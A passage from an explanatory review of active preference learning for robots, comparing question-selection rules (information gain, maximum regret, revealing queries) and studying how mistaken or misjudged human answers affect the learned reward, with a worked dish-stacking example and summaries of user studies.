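The robot can reuse its current sample of candidates for each possible answer, giving a pair more weight the more likely both candidates are to produce that answer.

The choice of f determines which questions are wasted. Trajectory C is the best under both θ3 and θ4, but the two weights rank A and B in opposite orders. If f compares only the best trajectories, the two candidates are equivalent and a question about A and B is wasted. If f compares complete rankings, they differ, so the robot should ask about A and B. With a ranking measure, the robot needs a representative set of trajectories but no planner. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the robot's updated belief in a candidate.

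The method also lets the robot ask about one setting while preparing for another, since the trajectories used in f can come from the setting where it will work. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient. It asked about the movements of one model of arm, and the researchers tested the learned reward on a different model. Another experiment used comments from a veterinary forum to learn a reward for good writing, then tested it on a philosophy forum. The new method beat information gain in both experiments and in an artificial task with 15 features, with improvements of up to 85%.

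All three experiments used comparisons, with simulated answers that were correct about 95% of the time. Ellis and colleagues scored the results with the same kinds of measure the robot was trying to improve, which favours the new method. They did not test maximum regret or report the regret of the resulting behaviour. The results are good evidence that information gain is wasteful when the robot will work somewhere new, but they are weaker evidence that the robot would act better there.

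*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical example of the same waste. The robot keeps a range of plausible values for the reward difference between the two options in each question. If the whole range is above or below zero, the person's preference is already clear. The robot therefore asks the question whose range extends furthest on the less likely side of zero, instead of the one that would most reduce uncertainty about the weights.

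The example has d questions, each about a different feature. The person cares strongly about every feature except one, whose weight is a small number ε. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of answers needed grows as d/ε² under a rule based on uncertainty about the weights and as d + 1/ε² under the new rule. With 10 features and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 1,000 and 110. Under the first rule, the robot measures all ten weights as precisely as the smallest one requires, whereas under the new rule it soon stops asking about the nine features the person cares strongly about. The example is constructed to show this difference, so the reduction would usually be smaller.

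### Why not simply ask the question that lowers regret most?

The most direct approach is to calculate how much regret would remain after the answer to each possible question. This is easy in the dish example. For each answer, the robot updates its belief, chooses the best trajectory for the average weights, and averages the regret over the three kinds of people.

| Query | Information gain (bits) | Maximum-regret score, undiscounted | Average regret after the answer |
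|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0.32 | 4.0 | 0.28 |
| {A, C} | 0.16 | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| {B, C} | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

All three methods rank the questions in the same order, but only the last column shows that {B, C} is useless if it is the only question asked. The robot would choose C whichever answer it received, so asking it would leave the robot's average regret at 0.50.

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) considered minimising regret directly for a robot that chooses a starting point and has an expert show it what to do from there. They explain in an appendix that they rejected this approach because it would take too much computation. For every reward the robot considers possible, and every demonstration the expert might then give, the robot would have to update its belief, find the best policy and calculate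 its regret. A single belief update took between 5 seconds and about 5 minutes in their experiments. This objection is weaker for comparisons with a linear reward, because there are only two possible answers and the robot can plan by searching a stored set of trajectories.

The appendix then rejects a second idea, choosing the demonstration that reveals the most about the size of the regret. Suppose one action is certain to earn 0. Of two others, one earns 50 and the other loses 100, but the robot doesn't know which is which. It takes the safe action, because picking randomly between the others would lose 25 on average. Its regret is then certain to be 50, so there is nothing to learn about the regret's size. The rule therefore gives a demonstration no value, even though one could show the robot how to earn 50.

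The solution, called PAC-EIG, compares each alternative action in every state separately with the one the robot plans to take. The alternative falls into one of three categories: no better, slightly better, or better by more than a set tolerance. The robot then requests the demonstration with the highest information gain about these categories. In the example, a demonstration is valuable because the robot doesn't know which of the two risky actions is better by more than the tolerance.

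"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means the robot's regret is very likely to be below a chosen limit. Bajgar and colleagues prove that the expected number of demonstrations needed to reach this standard is finite, even when the expert makes mistakes. Their bound on this number is of little use for planning a session. With the settings of their 10-by-10 grid, it comes to about 9 trillion demonstrations, whereas a variant of the method met the standard there within 50 steps.

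The benefit of targeting behaviour depended on the task. On the 10-by-10 grid, the robot could start from only two squares, so much of the grid hardly mattered. The PAC-EIG variant that gave more weight to squares the robot expected to visit reduced regret much faster than information gain about the reward. Without this weighting, PAC-EIG did no better than information gain. On an 8-by-8 grid where the robot could start anywhere, the two approaches performed about equally well. This fits the results for comparisons, where maximum regret had its clearest advantage in a building with many areas the robot would never cross.

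A robot that looks for large regrets can also ask in the wrong place. In an example adapted from the same paper, a choice between gaining and losing 2 leads to a choice between gaining and losing 10, and the robot doesn't know which option is which at either choice. A method called ActiveVaR requests a demonstration where the current policy's plausible losses are greatest. It therefore asks about the first choice, where a mistake can be followed by another at the second. If the robot is equally likely to start at either choice, its expected regret is 11. An expert's answer about the first choice alone lowers this to 10, while an answer about the second lowers it to 1.

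In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues tested ActiveVaR and information gain about the reward in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task that is too large for the earlier methods of updating beliefs. The robot chose starting points, and an artificial expert demonstrated 10 steps from each. Over 10 runs, both methods did substantially better than choosing starting points at random. This shows that a robot can apply either criterion in larger tasks, but the study leaves open which is better.

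### Can information gain focus on the differences that matter?

Two comparison methods from 2026 keep information gain as the score but change what the robot applies it to. In the study by Merker and colleagues, the robot starts with a wide belief about the weights that are still underspecified and a narrow one about the rest. Information gain then favours questions about the underspecified weights, because the robot has little to learn about the others. The method needs no planner, but a mistake about which weights are settled would be hard to correct.

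*CRED* combines the two approaches. The robot samples candidate weights from its belief, keeps a varied selection, and finds the best trajectory for each, much as in the maximum-regret algorithm. It then scores pairs of these trajectories by information gain about the weights. It repeats this in many imagined environments and asks its question in the most informative one it finds.

The dish example shows why changing the environment can help. In the original kitchen, the candidates θ3 and θ4 both produce C, so the robot would have nothing to compare. If it imagines a kitchen where a shelf blocks C, θ3 produces B and θ4 produces A, and the person's choice between them provides evidence about which candidate is right. The robot can prepare this way for kitchens it has not seen, as long as the imagined ones resemble them.

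In simulations of Lunar Lander, a coffee-carrying arm and a delivery robot, removing either the imagined environments or the varied candidates made learning slower or less accurate. The researchers then compared the method with two alternatives by asking 25 people six questions per task about the arm and the delivery robot. One alternative showed random trajectories in random environments. The other based its trajectories on the robot's average weights and added some random variation. The researchers told participants to keep the arm away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, so that the learned rewards could be compared with the intended ones.

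| Median result | *CRED* | Random trajectories | Average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended reward, arm | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the intended reward, delivery robot | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (out of 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

Most of the differences were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy between *CRED* and random trajectories in the arm task was not. The study measured how well the learned rewards matched the intended ones. It did not measure the regret of the robots' behaviour or include maximum-regret questions. It does provide evidence from real people that trajectories with a recognisable purpose are easier to compare than random ones.

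In the delivery simulations, random trajectories in random environments were competitive with the full method, partly because they did not have to reach the goal, so they covered a wider range of features. But real participants found such trajectories harder to interpret, and the robot learned less from their answers. Participants answered only a small number of questions, which may explain some of the difference from the simulations, where even the full method needed about 16 questions to learn the delivery task.

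## What do the robot's questions tell the person?

Every rule so far, whether it targets the weights or the behaviour, chooses questions by what the robot will gain from the answer. But the person may also draw conclusions about the robot from the options it shows. Habibian and colleagues built their method on this observation. If the robot stacks the dishes correctly in both options but carries them at different heights, a person will probably conclude that it knows where the dishes go and is unsure how high to carry them. If the stacking varies too, the person will think it is unsure about both.

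A robot that chooses questions by information gain can mislead people about what it knows. In the paper's example, the robot already knows where to stack the dishes and is unsure only how high to move above the table. Its most informative question offers a choice between two trajectories. One stays near the table and stacks the dishes, while the other stays high throughout and so never stacks them. The robot can allow for the difference in stacking when it interprets the answer, but to the person it still appears not to know where the dishes go.

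### How might a person interpret a question?

To avoid this, the robot has to predict what a person will conclude from a question. As before, z* summarises the robot's belief by the mean and spread of each feature over the trajectories it would choose. The model assumes that people expect a question to resemble z*, so that the average of its options matches what the robot would do and the differences between them match how unsure it is.

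For a question Q, write μ_Q for the mean of each feature over the options and σ_Q for its standard deviation. With two options, the mean lies halfway between them and the standard deviation is half the difference. A person who supposed that the robot had learned z would expect it to ask Q with probability

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²).

The person then works backwards by Bayes' rule, from the questions to what the robot must have learned. The model assumes that they remember only the last k questions, and that they think of z as constant over that stretch:

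person's belief in z ∝ P(z) × P(Q_1 | z) × ... × P(Q_k | z).

Here P(z) is what the person believed beforehand, and Q_1 to Q_k are the questions they remember. If they start with no opinion, so that P(z) is the same for every z, their best guess is the average of (μ_Q, σ_Q) over those questions. The more questions they remember, the more confident they are in that guess.

The person's answers do not appear in this formula. Treating z as constant ignores that the robot learns from each answer, so the person in the model never reasons, "I told it that I prefer B, so it must know that by now." Real people may well reason this way, especially early on.

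### Which question reveals the most?

A revealing query is the question that maximizes the person's belief in the true z*. If the person starts with no opinion and remembers only the latest question, this is the question whose mean and spread are closest to z*. To calculate z*, the robot must find the best trajectory for each candidate, so it needs a planner, as it does for maximum regret.

At the start of the dish example, {A, B} is both the most revealing question and the most informative. The robot does not yet know whether to favour height or stacking, and {A, B} shows the two extremes. Once the person has answered B, the most revealing question and the most informative question are different. At that point, z* has a mean height of 1.48 with a spread of 0.63, and a mean stacking error of 0.34 with a spread of 0.53.

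| Query | Information gain (bits) | Squared distance from z* | Match with z* | Information gain + match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0.16 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| {A, C} | 0.07 | 1.85 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| {B, C} | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The match is exp(−squared distance), which is 1 for a question that fits z* perfectly.

A robot using information gain would ask {A, B} again, whereas the revealing rule picks {B, C}. The query {A, B} fits the robot's belief before the first answer (squared distance 0.08) much better than its current belief, so a person who follows the model would conclude that the robot had learned almost nothing from their answer. The query {B, C} correctly shows that the robot now expects to stack quite well and carry the dishes high. A person with weights θ3, who wants the dishes carried lower than in B, could notice the problem.

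But {B, C} gives the robot less than a quarter as much information, and this person finds it hard to answer. In the paper's own example, the revealing question gives the robot no information. Both trajectories stack the dishes, but one moves low and then high while the other moves high and then low. This shows the person that the robot is unsure about the height. However, both trajectories have the same average height, so the robot can't learn from the person's choice which height they prefer.

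When the person remembers more than one question, the model can favour a question that overstates the robot's confidence, to make up for an earlier one that is out of date. Suppose the person remembers two questions and has just seen {A, B}. Asking {B, C} next would bring the average of the two questions to within a squared distance of 0.16 from z*. Showing B twice would bring it to within 0.05, because two identical options would offset the wide spread of {A, B}.

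### Combining the two aims

Habibian and colleagues combine the two aims in one score:

score = information gain + λ × (person's belief in z* after the question).

The number λ sets how much weight the robot gives to revealing what it has learned. At λ = 0, the robot considers only information gain, and as λ grows very large, it considers only the person's belief. The last column of the table uses λ = 1, with the match in place of the person's belief, and the robot asks {B, C}. With λ below about 0.24, it would repeat {A, B}. These values depend on the scale used for the belief, because the formula adds a number of bits to a probability. A designer therefore has to find a suitable λ by experiment.

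With only three trajectories to choose from, the robot has to pick one aim over the other, but with more options it can often find a question that serves both. In the paper's example, one trajectory stays low and stacks the dishes, while the other starts high and comes down to stack them. The average heights differ, so the answer is informative, and both trajectories stack the dishes correctly, so the person can see that the robot has learned this part of the task.

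Habibian and colleagues prove that a robot using this score gradually shifts towards asking purely revealing questions. The proof assumes that the person's preferences never change and that the person always picks the option with the higher reward. Each answer then leaves the robot less to learn from the next, so information gain falls towards zero and eventually only the second term of the score matters.

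The assumption of error-free answers conflicts with the rest of the paper, where simulated users make mistakes and sometimes say "I don't know", but the conclusion holds without it. In the dish example, the robot starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so all the answers together can remove at most 1.58 bits on average. If the robot keeps asking, the information gain of its questions must shrink towards zero even when answers are noisy, as long as they follow the robot's choice model.

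The assumption that preferences are fixed matters more. A robot that has stopped seeking information will be slow to notice that the person has changed their mind, although its questions will at least show the person what it still believes.

When the robot is completely certain, z* has no spread, and the most revealing question shows the learned trajectory twice. Under volume removal, such a question was a failure because the robot learns nothing from the answer, but here it demonstrates to the person what the robot has learned. A robot can be certain and wrong, for instance after several mistaken answers, and the person can see the mistake before the robot starts work. They cannot correct it by answering, though, because both options are the same.

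### Can people tell what the robot is unsure about?

The approach depends on people taking variation as a sign of uncertainty. Habibian and colleagues tested this online with 50 participants, who watched videos of a robot arm moving across a table. The robot had to learn how high to move, how far to stay from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. In three of the six rounds, it was unsure only about the height, and in the other three, about both the height and the distance from the ball. Each round contained three revealing questions. Participants then rated the robot's understanding of each preference out of 5.

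A second survey, also with 50 people, tested whether the robot should show its uncertainty about one feature at a time. The robot was unsure about the height and the ball, and it either varied both in every question or varied one per question.

| Survey and what the robot was unsure about | Height | Ball | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, height only | 2.71 | 4.67 | 4.15 |
| First survey, height and ball | 2.22 | 2.17 | 3.57 |
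| Second survey, height and ball varied together | 2.48 | 2.18 | 3.38 |
| Second survey, height and ball varied separately | 2.22 | 2.34 | 3.66 |

In the first survey, participants rated the features the robot knew significantly higher than those it didn't. Nobody told them what the robot knew, so this is good evidence that people can infer it from the robot's questions. They were better at telling which features it was unsure about than at judging how unsure it was. When it was unsure only about the height, their average rating of 2.71 was close to the middle of the scale.

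The survey also made the task easier than it would be in practice. Participants were not teaching the robot, so they had no preferences of their own to think about, and the rating form told them which three features to look for. They also saw only revealing questions, so the survey can't show whether people understand the robot better from these than from questions chosen by information gain or at random.

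In the second survey, Habibian and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that varied the features together and questions that varied them separately, and they concluded that people understood both kinds equally well. But their test compared the overall level of the ratings, when the relevant measure is the gap between the feature the robot knew and the two it didn't. This gap was about 1.4 points when the features varied separately and about 1.1 when they varied together, and the paper doesn't report whether that difference is significant. The researchers expect that varying all the features at once would stop working with more than a few features.

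### Did simulated people understand the robot better?

Habibian and colleagues also tested the revealing rule and the combined score in the simulations where they found that information-gain questions grow harder. The robot arm had to learn the same three preferences as in the surveys, and the self-driving car had to learn preferences about speed, obstacles and lane position. The simulated users interpreted questions according to the model of the person described above and remembered three questions. The combined score used λ = 1.

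The results for the robot arm after 20 questions were as follows.

| Way of choosing questions | Understanding error | Robot regret | "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.69 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Information gain | 0.73 | below 0.01 | 30% |
| Revealing | 0.37 | 0.02 | 18% |
| Combined | 0.39 | below 0.01 | 33% |

Users understood the robot as poorly with information-gain questions as with random ones, while revealing questions left regret about as high as random ones did. The combined rule nearly matched the best method on each measure. The paper describes its questions as slightly easier than information-gain questions over the whole session, but by the end, users said "I don't know" about equally often to both.

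The simulation's design made some drop in understanding error almost certain. The revealing robot chose questions to raise the simulated person's belief in z*, and that person interpreted them with the same formula the robot used. If real people interpret questions differently, the gain could be smaller or disappear.

The regret figures are more informative, because they depend on how users answer the questions, not on how they interpret them. In these two tasks, the robot usually had enough questions to choose from to find ones that both revealed a lot to the person and taught the robot a lot, which was not certain before the experiment. After 20 questions, the differences in regret were small in absolute terms, because even the robot that asked at random had learned most of what it needed. Robots using information gain or the combined rule mainly learned it sooner.

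### How much should the robot reveal, and how much must people remember?

The researchers also tried values of λ from 0.5 to 1,000 in the arm task. Even at 0.5, the robot's questions revealed more than information-gain questions. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered understanding error from 0.39 to 0.33 but raised regret from 0.001 to 0.008. Raising it to 100 increased regret to 0.020 without reducing understanding error any further. The paper recommends starting with λ = 1.

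Memory made a larger difference. When simulated users remembered only the latest question, their understanding of the robot did not improve over the session. When they remembered three, the error fell to 0.36, and it was 0.26 with ten questions and 0.30 with all twenty. The slight rise with all twenty may occur because those users also average over the early questions, which the robot asked when it knew very little. Memory had no effect on regret because it did not change how the users answered.

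Small differences between these settings are not reliable. With identical settings (λ = 1 and k = 3), the understanding error was 0.390 in one comparison and 0.358 in the other. The difference between 0.7 and 0.4 is far larger than this variation, but the differences among values of λ from 10 upwards are not.

### What happened with a physical robot?

In the first study with a physical robot, ten people taught a Fetch robot to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects onto shelves. Each person taught every task twice, once with information-gain questions and once with combined questions, without knowing which was which. The robot asked eight questions each time, chosen from only 100 to 200 possible questions. For each question, it performed one trajectory, returned to the start and then performed a second.

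Participants then rated pairs of statements on a seven-point scale.

| Average rating (out of 7) | Information gain | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| The questions revealed what the robot had learned | 3.12 | 5.22 |
| The robot focused on specific parts of the task | 3.72 | 4.97 |
| The questions were easy to answer | 4.12 | 5.40 |
| The learned behaviour matched the person's preferences | 5.47 | 5.92 |

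The first three differences were significant and the last was not. The result for ease is surprising, because the two kinds of question were about equally hard for simulated users. The simulations measured difficulty only by how close the options were in reward. Real people may also have found it easier to compare trajectories that differed in fewer ways, or that looked more like sensible attempts at the task.

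The significance tests probably overstate the evidence. They seem to count several ratings from the same person as if they came from different people, so the p-values are smaller than they should be with only ten participants. With so few people, the result in the last row also doesn't rule out a modest difference in what the robot learned.

For each question, the researchers also added up the feature distances between the options and the trajectory the robot eventually learned. In the dish example, if the robot ends up choosing B, the sum is 2.83 for {A, B} and 1.12 for {B, C}. With the combined rule, the sum fell as the session went on, while with information gain the options stayed far from the learned trajectory. This confirms that the combined rule behaves as the proof predicts, but it doesn't show that people understood the robot.

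People could rate the questions as revealing a lot and still draw the wrong conclusions from them. The Sort task in the second study tests their conclusions more directly. Ten new participants each answered 12 questions, from which the robot could learn only which shelf to use and how far back to place the cup, not which cup to pick up.

After the information-gain questions, participants rated the robot's knowledge of the shelf 4.50 out of 7 and its knowledge of the distance 4.15. Both ratings were close to the middle of the scale, even though the robot had learned about both. Participants also failed to notice that it hadn't learned which cup to pick up. After the combined questions, the ratings for shelf and distance rose to 6.05 and 6.60, and participants recognised that the robot hadn't learned which cup to pick up.

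This is the best evidence that revealing questions work on people, because participants were teaching the robot themselves and the study included a comparison. But the case was easy, with only three features, one of which the robot could never learn. A robot that is somewhat unsure about several features at once would be harder to read. The analysis again seems to treat repeated ratings as independent. In the same study, participants also taught the robot to stack dishes and decided when it was ready to work.

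### Can people see the robot improve?

People may judge a robot's progress more by how good the options are than by how much they vary. In the dish example, the options in {A, B} have an average reward of −1.4 for a person with weights θ3, compared with −1.1 for {B, C}. After asking {A, B}, the robot would therefore show this person improvement by asking {B, C}, but not by repeating {A, B}. The ratings in the studies by Habibian and colleagues could partly reflect this, since the combined rule shows options that look more and more like the learned behaviour.

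*Improving through Interaction*, published in March 2026, tests a method that aims directly at visible improvement. The method, called CMA-ES-IG, searches for good trajectories by moving a cloud of candidates through the space of features:

1. It draws many candidates at random from the cloud.
2. It sorts them into a few groups of similar candidates and shows the person the centre of each group, so that the options are easy to tell apart.
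3. The person ranks the options.
4. The cloud moves towards the options the person ranked highly, and stretches in directions that look promising.

The robot also uses the rankings to update its belief about the weights, but the next options come from the cloud, not from that belief. These options can therefore show the person that the search is progressing without accurately showing what the robot believes or how unsure it is.

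In simulations with 4 to 32 features, users ranked four options at a time over 30 rounds. The options had a higher average reward with CMA-ES-IG than with information gain at every number of features. Averaged over the session, regret was higher with CMA-ES-IG for 4 features (0.27 versus 0.12) but lower for 32 features (1.45 versus 2.12). So with few features, as in most of the studies described so far, the robot showed better options but learned more slowly.

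The paper reports that CMA-ES-IG was no more than 0.03 worse than information gain in four simulated robot tasks with four features each. But its table shows a larger gap in one of them, choosing a robot's voice, where average regret was 0.082 with CMA-ES-IG and 0.017 with information gain.

In the user study, 14 people taught a robot arm how to hand them objects and a small tabletop robot how to express emotions through gestures. They rated how much the robot adapted to them on a scale from 0 to 8, and CMA-ES-IG scored significantly higher than information gain (5.18 versus 4.48). They also ranked CMA-ES-IG significantly higher overall, but did not find it significantly easier to use.

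These results support the complaint that information-gain questions hide the robot's progress, but they don't show that people understood the robot better. The study measured whether people felt the robot was adapting, but did not compare that impression with what the robot had learned. Participants could also press a button at any time to see the trajectory the robot currently rated best, so their impression may not have come only from the options they ranked.

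The study also raises a difficulty for Habibian and colleagues' model. The study's robots used features that a neural network had extracted from recorded movements, with no names such as "height" or "distance from the ball". A person may not notice when such a feature varies, or may see several things change at once. Matching z* in those features would then reveal little.

### What else do people read into a robot's behaviour?

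People infer many things from watching a robot learn, including its uncertainty about features. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied robots that learned by trial and error without asking questions. First, nine people watched a simulated character find its way across a frozen lake and described its learning aloud. They commented on its goals, knowledge, decision-making and learning. In a larger online study, 34 people watched clips from the early, middle and late stages of training for a cleaning robot and an arm that pushed a box of medication across a table. They gave 816 written responses.

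These observers judged the robots' overall progress well. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose over time, and they correctly saw that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm learned faster later. Comments that a robot lacked knowledge had almost disappeared by the last clips. This fits the assumption that people infer what a robot knows from what it does, although the study did not cover uncertainty about particular features.

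Some observers also inferred goals and abilities that weren't there. One thought the character on the lake was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. Others described careful planning or remembering. Habibian and colleagues' model does not account for such conclusions, because it assumes that people consider only the mean and spread of features the robot already tracks. Someone who saw the arm move slowly in both options might decide that it was being careful with the dishes, even if speed was not one of the features it tracked.

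People may also consider why the robot asked a question. *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (2024) distinguishes literal questions, which seek information, from rhetorical ones, which convey it. A person can tell them apart by comparing how likely the robot would be to ask the question for each purpose, averaged over everything the robot might believe. To help people recognise a question as rhetorical, the robot can choose one with an obvious answer.

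When the robot asks {A, B} a second time, the person in Habibian and colleagues' model concludes that the robot has learned almost nothing. But a robot that uses information gain asks {A, B} both before and after the first answer. Someone who knew that the robot was only seeking information would draw no conclusion from the repetition, and so would not be misled. A short explanation of how the robot chooses its questions might therefore prevent some of the misunderstanding, but none of the studies tested this.

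Another remedy is for the robot to say what it is unsure about. In Merker and colleagues' study, naming the uncertain feature significantly raised participants' ratings of how well they understood the purpose of the queries. Mirenzi and Admoni go further and have the robot make statements outside its questions. Explanations can have a drawback similar to that of revealing questions. In Merker and colleagues' simulations with one underspecified feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. Users who attended only to the named feature gave the robot no information about how to balance it against the others.

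A robot could also check what the person has understood, instead of relying on a fixed model of how people interpret it. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) tested this with simulated robots that already had a reward function and had to explain it to people. For example, a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, which shows that its penalty for crossing mud is at least twice its penalty for a step. The robot then asks the person to predict its route in a new situation. If the prediction is wrong, the robot revises its estimate of what the person believes, shows the correct route, and gives another demonstration and another test.

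This approach reduced the regret of people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret measures how much worse the predicted routes were than the best ones under the robot's own reward. A robot that is still learning could use similar tests, such as asking the person to predict how high it will carry the next plate. But each test takes time that the person could have spent answering a question about their preferences, and each answer changes what the robot has to explain.

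## How much does a wrong answer cost the robot?

The robot in the dish example starts with a belief-averaged regret of 0.267. If it asks about A and B and the person correctly answers B, its regret falls to 0.155. If the person answers A by mistake, the regret rises to 0.394, because the robot now gives most of its belief to θ1, the candidate that cares only about height. A person with weights θ3 makes this mistake 40% of the time, so on average the question lowers the regret only to 0.251. The mistakes cancel about six sevenths of the improvement that error-free answers would bring.

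The effect on the robot's behaviour can be larger. Before the question, a robot that acts on its average weights chooses C, and its regret is zero. After the wrong answer, it chooses A, which keeps the dishes low but misses the stack, and its regret rises to 0.6.

A single mistake is usually easy to repair. If the robot repeats the question and the person now answers B, the regret falls to 0.187, lower than before the robot asked anything. People with weights θ3 would contradict themselves like this 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people with weights θ1 or θ2, so the contradiction is evidence for θ3. Repeating the question works only if the answers are independent and the robot knows how often to expect mistakes.

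### What if the robot misjudges how reliable the person is?

The rationality coefficient in the choice model determines how strongly the robot reacts to each answer. The table below shows belief-averaged regrets after one question about A and B. The person has weights θ3 and a true coefficient of 1, but the robot may assume another value.

| Coefficient the robot assumes | After the right answer | After the wrong answer | Average |
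|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.237 | 0.297 | 0.261 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.155 | 0.394 | 0.251 |
| 5 | 0.106 | 0.536 | 0.279 |
| No mistakes possible | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.301 |

A robot that underestimates how reliably the person answers learns slowly but loses little. If it overestimates their reliability, its average regret ends up higher than the 0.267 it started with, so on average it would have done better to ask nothing.

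Overconfidence also makes mistakes harder to undo. Suppose a person with weights θ2 picks A over B by mistake, which happens 12% of the time if their true coefficient is 1. A robot that assumes the correct coefficient needs about three right answers to the same question to restore the relative probability of θ2 and θ3. A robot that assumes a coefficient of 5 needs about 62, because at that coefficient someone with weights θ2 would almost never make this mistake. One safeguard is to assume a fixed chance of a slip, however easy the question is. If the overconfident robot allowed for a 10% chance that the person presses the wrong button, it would need about six right answers instead of 62.

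Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, also found that overestimating people's reliability did more harm than underestimating it. They simulated people who gave a robot five pieces of feedback about a small grid world. When people were much less reliable than the robot's default coefficient of 1 implied, the robot had much higher regret than one that had first estimated the coefficient in a calibration phase, using people's feedback about rewards it already knew. The researchers recommend erring on the low side when no good estimate is available.

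Seven people then took part in a user study. Estimating the coefficient improved learning from their demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. The options in the study were much easier to compare than those in many robot queries.

The advice to err on the low side suits short sessions. In the dish example, a robot that assumes a coefficient of 0.2 would expect a person with weights θ2 to answer B 60% of the time, which is how often the real person, with weights θ3, answers B. If the robot kept asking about A and B, it would eventually settle on the wrong weights, θ2. But it would need about 180 answers before it considered θ2 ten times as likely as θ3, so the problem hardly matters in a session of 20 questions.

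Mistakes can also harm robots that learn a neural network instead of a weighted sum. For their *B-Pref* benchmark, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers who each had one flaw, and used them to test two learning algorithms on walking and manipulation tasks. One teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, another followed the logistic formula, and a third paid more attention to the end of each clip. Others skipped questions when neither clip was good or called similar clips equal.

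Both algorithms often performed poorly with teachers who gave wrong answers, but they handled skipped questions and ties fairly well. On a difficult four-legged walking task, teachers who skipped questions or declared ties produced better results than a teacher who always picked the better clip, which is a further reason to let people decline to choose. Label smoothing, a standard technique that makes a model less certain of every answer it learns from, did not solve the problem of wrong answers.

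### Which errors do more questions average out?

Suppose an attentive person with weights θ3 answers the query {A, B} ten times, independently, and wrongly picks A four times. The robot's belief in θ3 rises to 0.93 and its belief-averaged regret falls to 0.015. The robot still learns what the person wants because its choice model predicts that someone with weights θ3 will answer this query wrongly 40% of the time.

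The same ten answers could mislead the robot if they came from someone with weights θ2 who was watching a blurred video. That person's mistakes would be random but much more frequent than the model predicts. The robot would again become nearly certain of θ3 and choose C, with a regret of 0.5.

Systematic errors push the answers in a consistent direction. The next table shows what a robot would conclude if it asked a person with weights θ3 about A and B many times, always assuming a coefficient of 1 and full attention to both features. In the last row, the person also dislikes clatter, which the robot does not measure. B makes enough clatter to lower its reward by 2, while A and C are quiet.

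| Person's situation | Share who answer A | Candidate the robot settles on | Robot's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees and weighs both features | 40% | θ3 | C | 0 |
| Notices only the height | 77% | θ1 | A | 0.6 |
| Watches from above and cannot see the height | 17% | θ2 | B | 0.2 |
| Also dislikes clatter | 83% | θ1 | A | 0.6 |

The number of wrong answers is a poor guide to the damage. The person who watches from above picks the wrong option less than half as often as the attentive person, yet the robot learns the wrong weights from their answers. The person who dislikes clatter usually answers correctly, because A is better than B for them, but the robot attributes the choice to height.

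Asking different questions would help in the last case. Someone with those preferences would usually pick C over A, since both are quiet, and this would count against θ1. Different questions do not help when a person consistently ignores height or stacking, because they answer every question like someone who does not care about it. The robot then needs another source of information, such as a different camera angle or a reason to suspect that the person overlooked something.

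### Does a slightly wrong choice model cause only a slight error?

No choice model will describe people perfectly, so it matters whether small inaccuracies have only small effects. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this for robots that learn from demonstrations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the inaccuracy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how people act and how the robot expects them to act. For answers to {A, B}, this divergence is 0.40 bits for the person who notices only the height and 0.18 bits for the one who watches from above.

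The first result is that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small difference between a person's behaviour and the robot's model can lead the robot to infer badly wrong weights. The proof relies on a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the robot observes, and real people are unlikely to deviate in this way.

The second result gives a guarantee under an extra assumption:

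average squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence.

The assumption is called strong log-concavity. The constant c measures how sharply an action's probability responds to changes in the weights. Roughly, once increasing a weight has made an action less likely, increasing it further must not make the action more likely again. If the assumption holds, making the model more accurate lowers the limit on the error in proportion.

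The guarantee would be harder to use for comparisons, because a robot with a perfect model of how people answer would still learn nothing about how much they care about height if its questions never varied the height.

Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, the simulated landing task. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. The researchers started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot and gradually made it more like the real players. As the model's error shrank, so did the error in the learned reward, and they saw no sign of a small inaccuracy in the model causing a very large error in the reward.

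This is encouraging, but the robot had only one number to learn, the position of the landing pad. The study also measured errors in the reward, not regret. The researchers point out that some environments amplify small disagreements about the reward, so they could not set a limit on how much worse the robot would behave without knowing where it would work.

### What do errors do to reward models trained on human comparisons?

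Recent evidence on wrong answers comes mostly from chatbots, whose developers train reward models on many thousands of human choices between responses. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the choices from a public collection, then trained reward models on the result. For one model, swapping 16% of the choices halved the average gap in score between preferred and rejected responses. For a larger model, halving the gap took swapping 33%.

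A smaller gap need not change which response scores higher, so these figures do not measure regret. At an error rate of 50%, the labels contain no information about people's preferences, yet longer responses tended to score higher. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39. Random errors can therefore leave a flexible model with a systematic bias that did not come from people.

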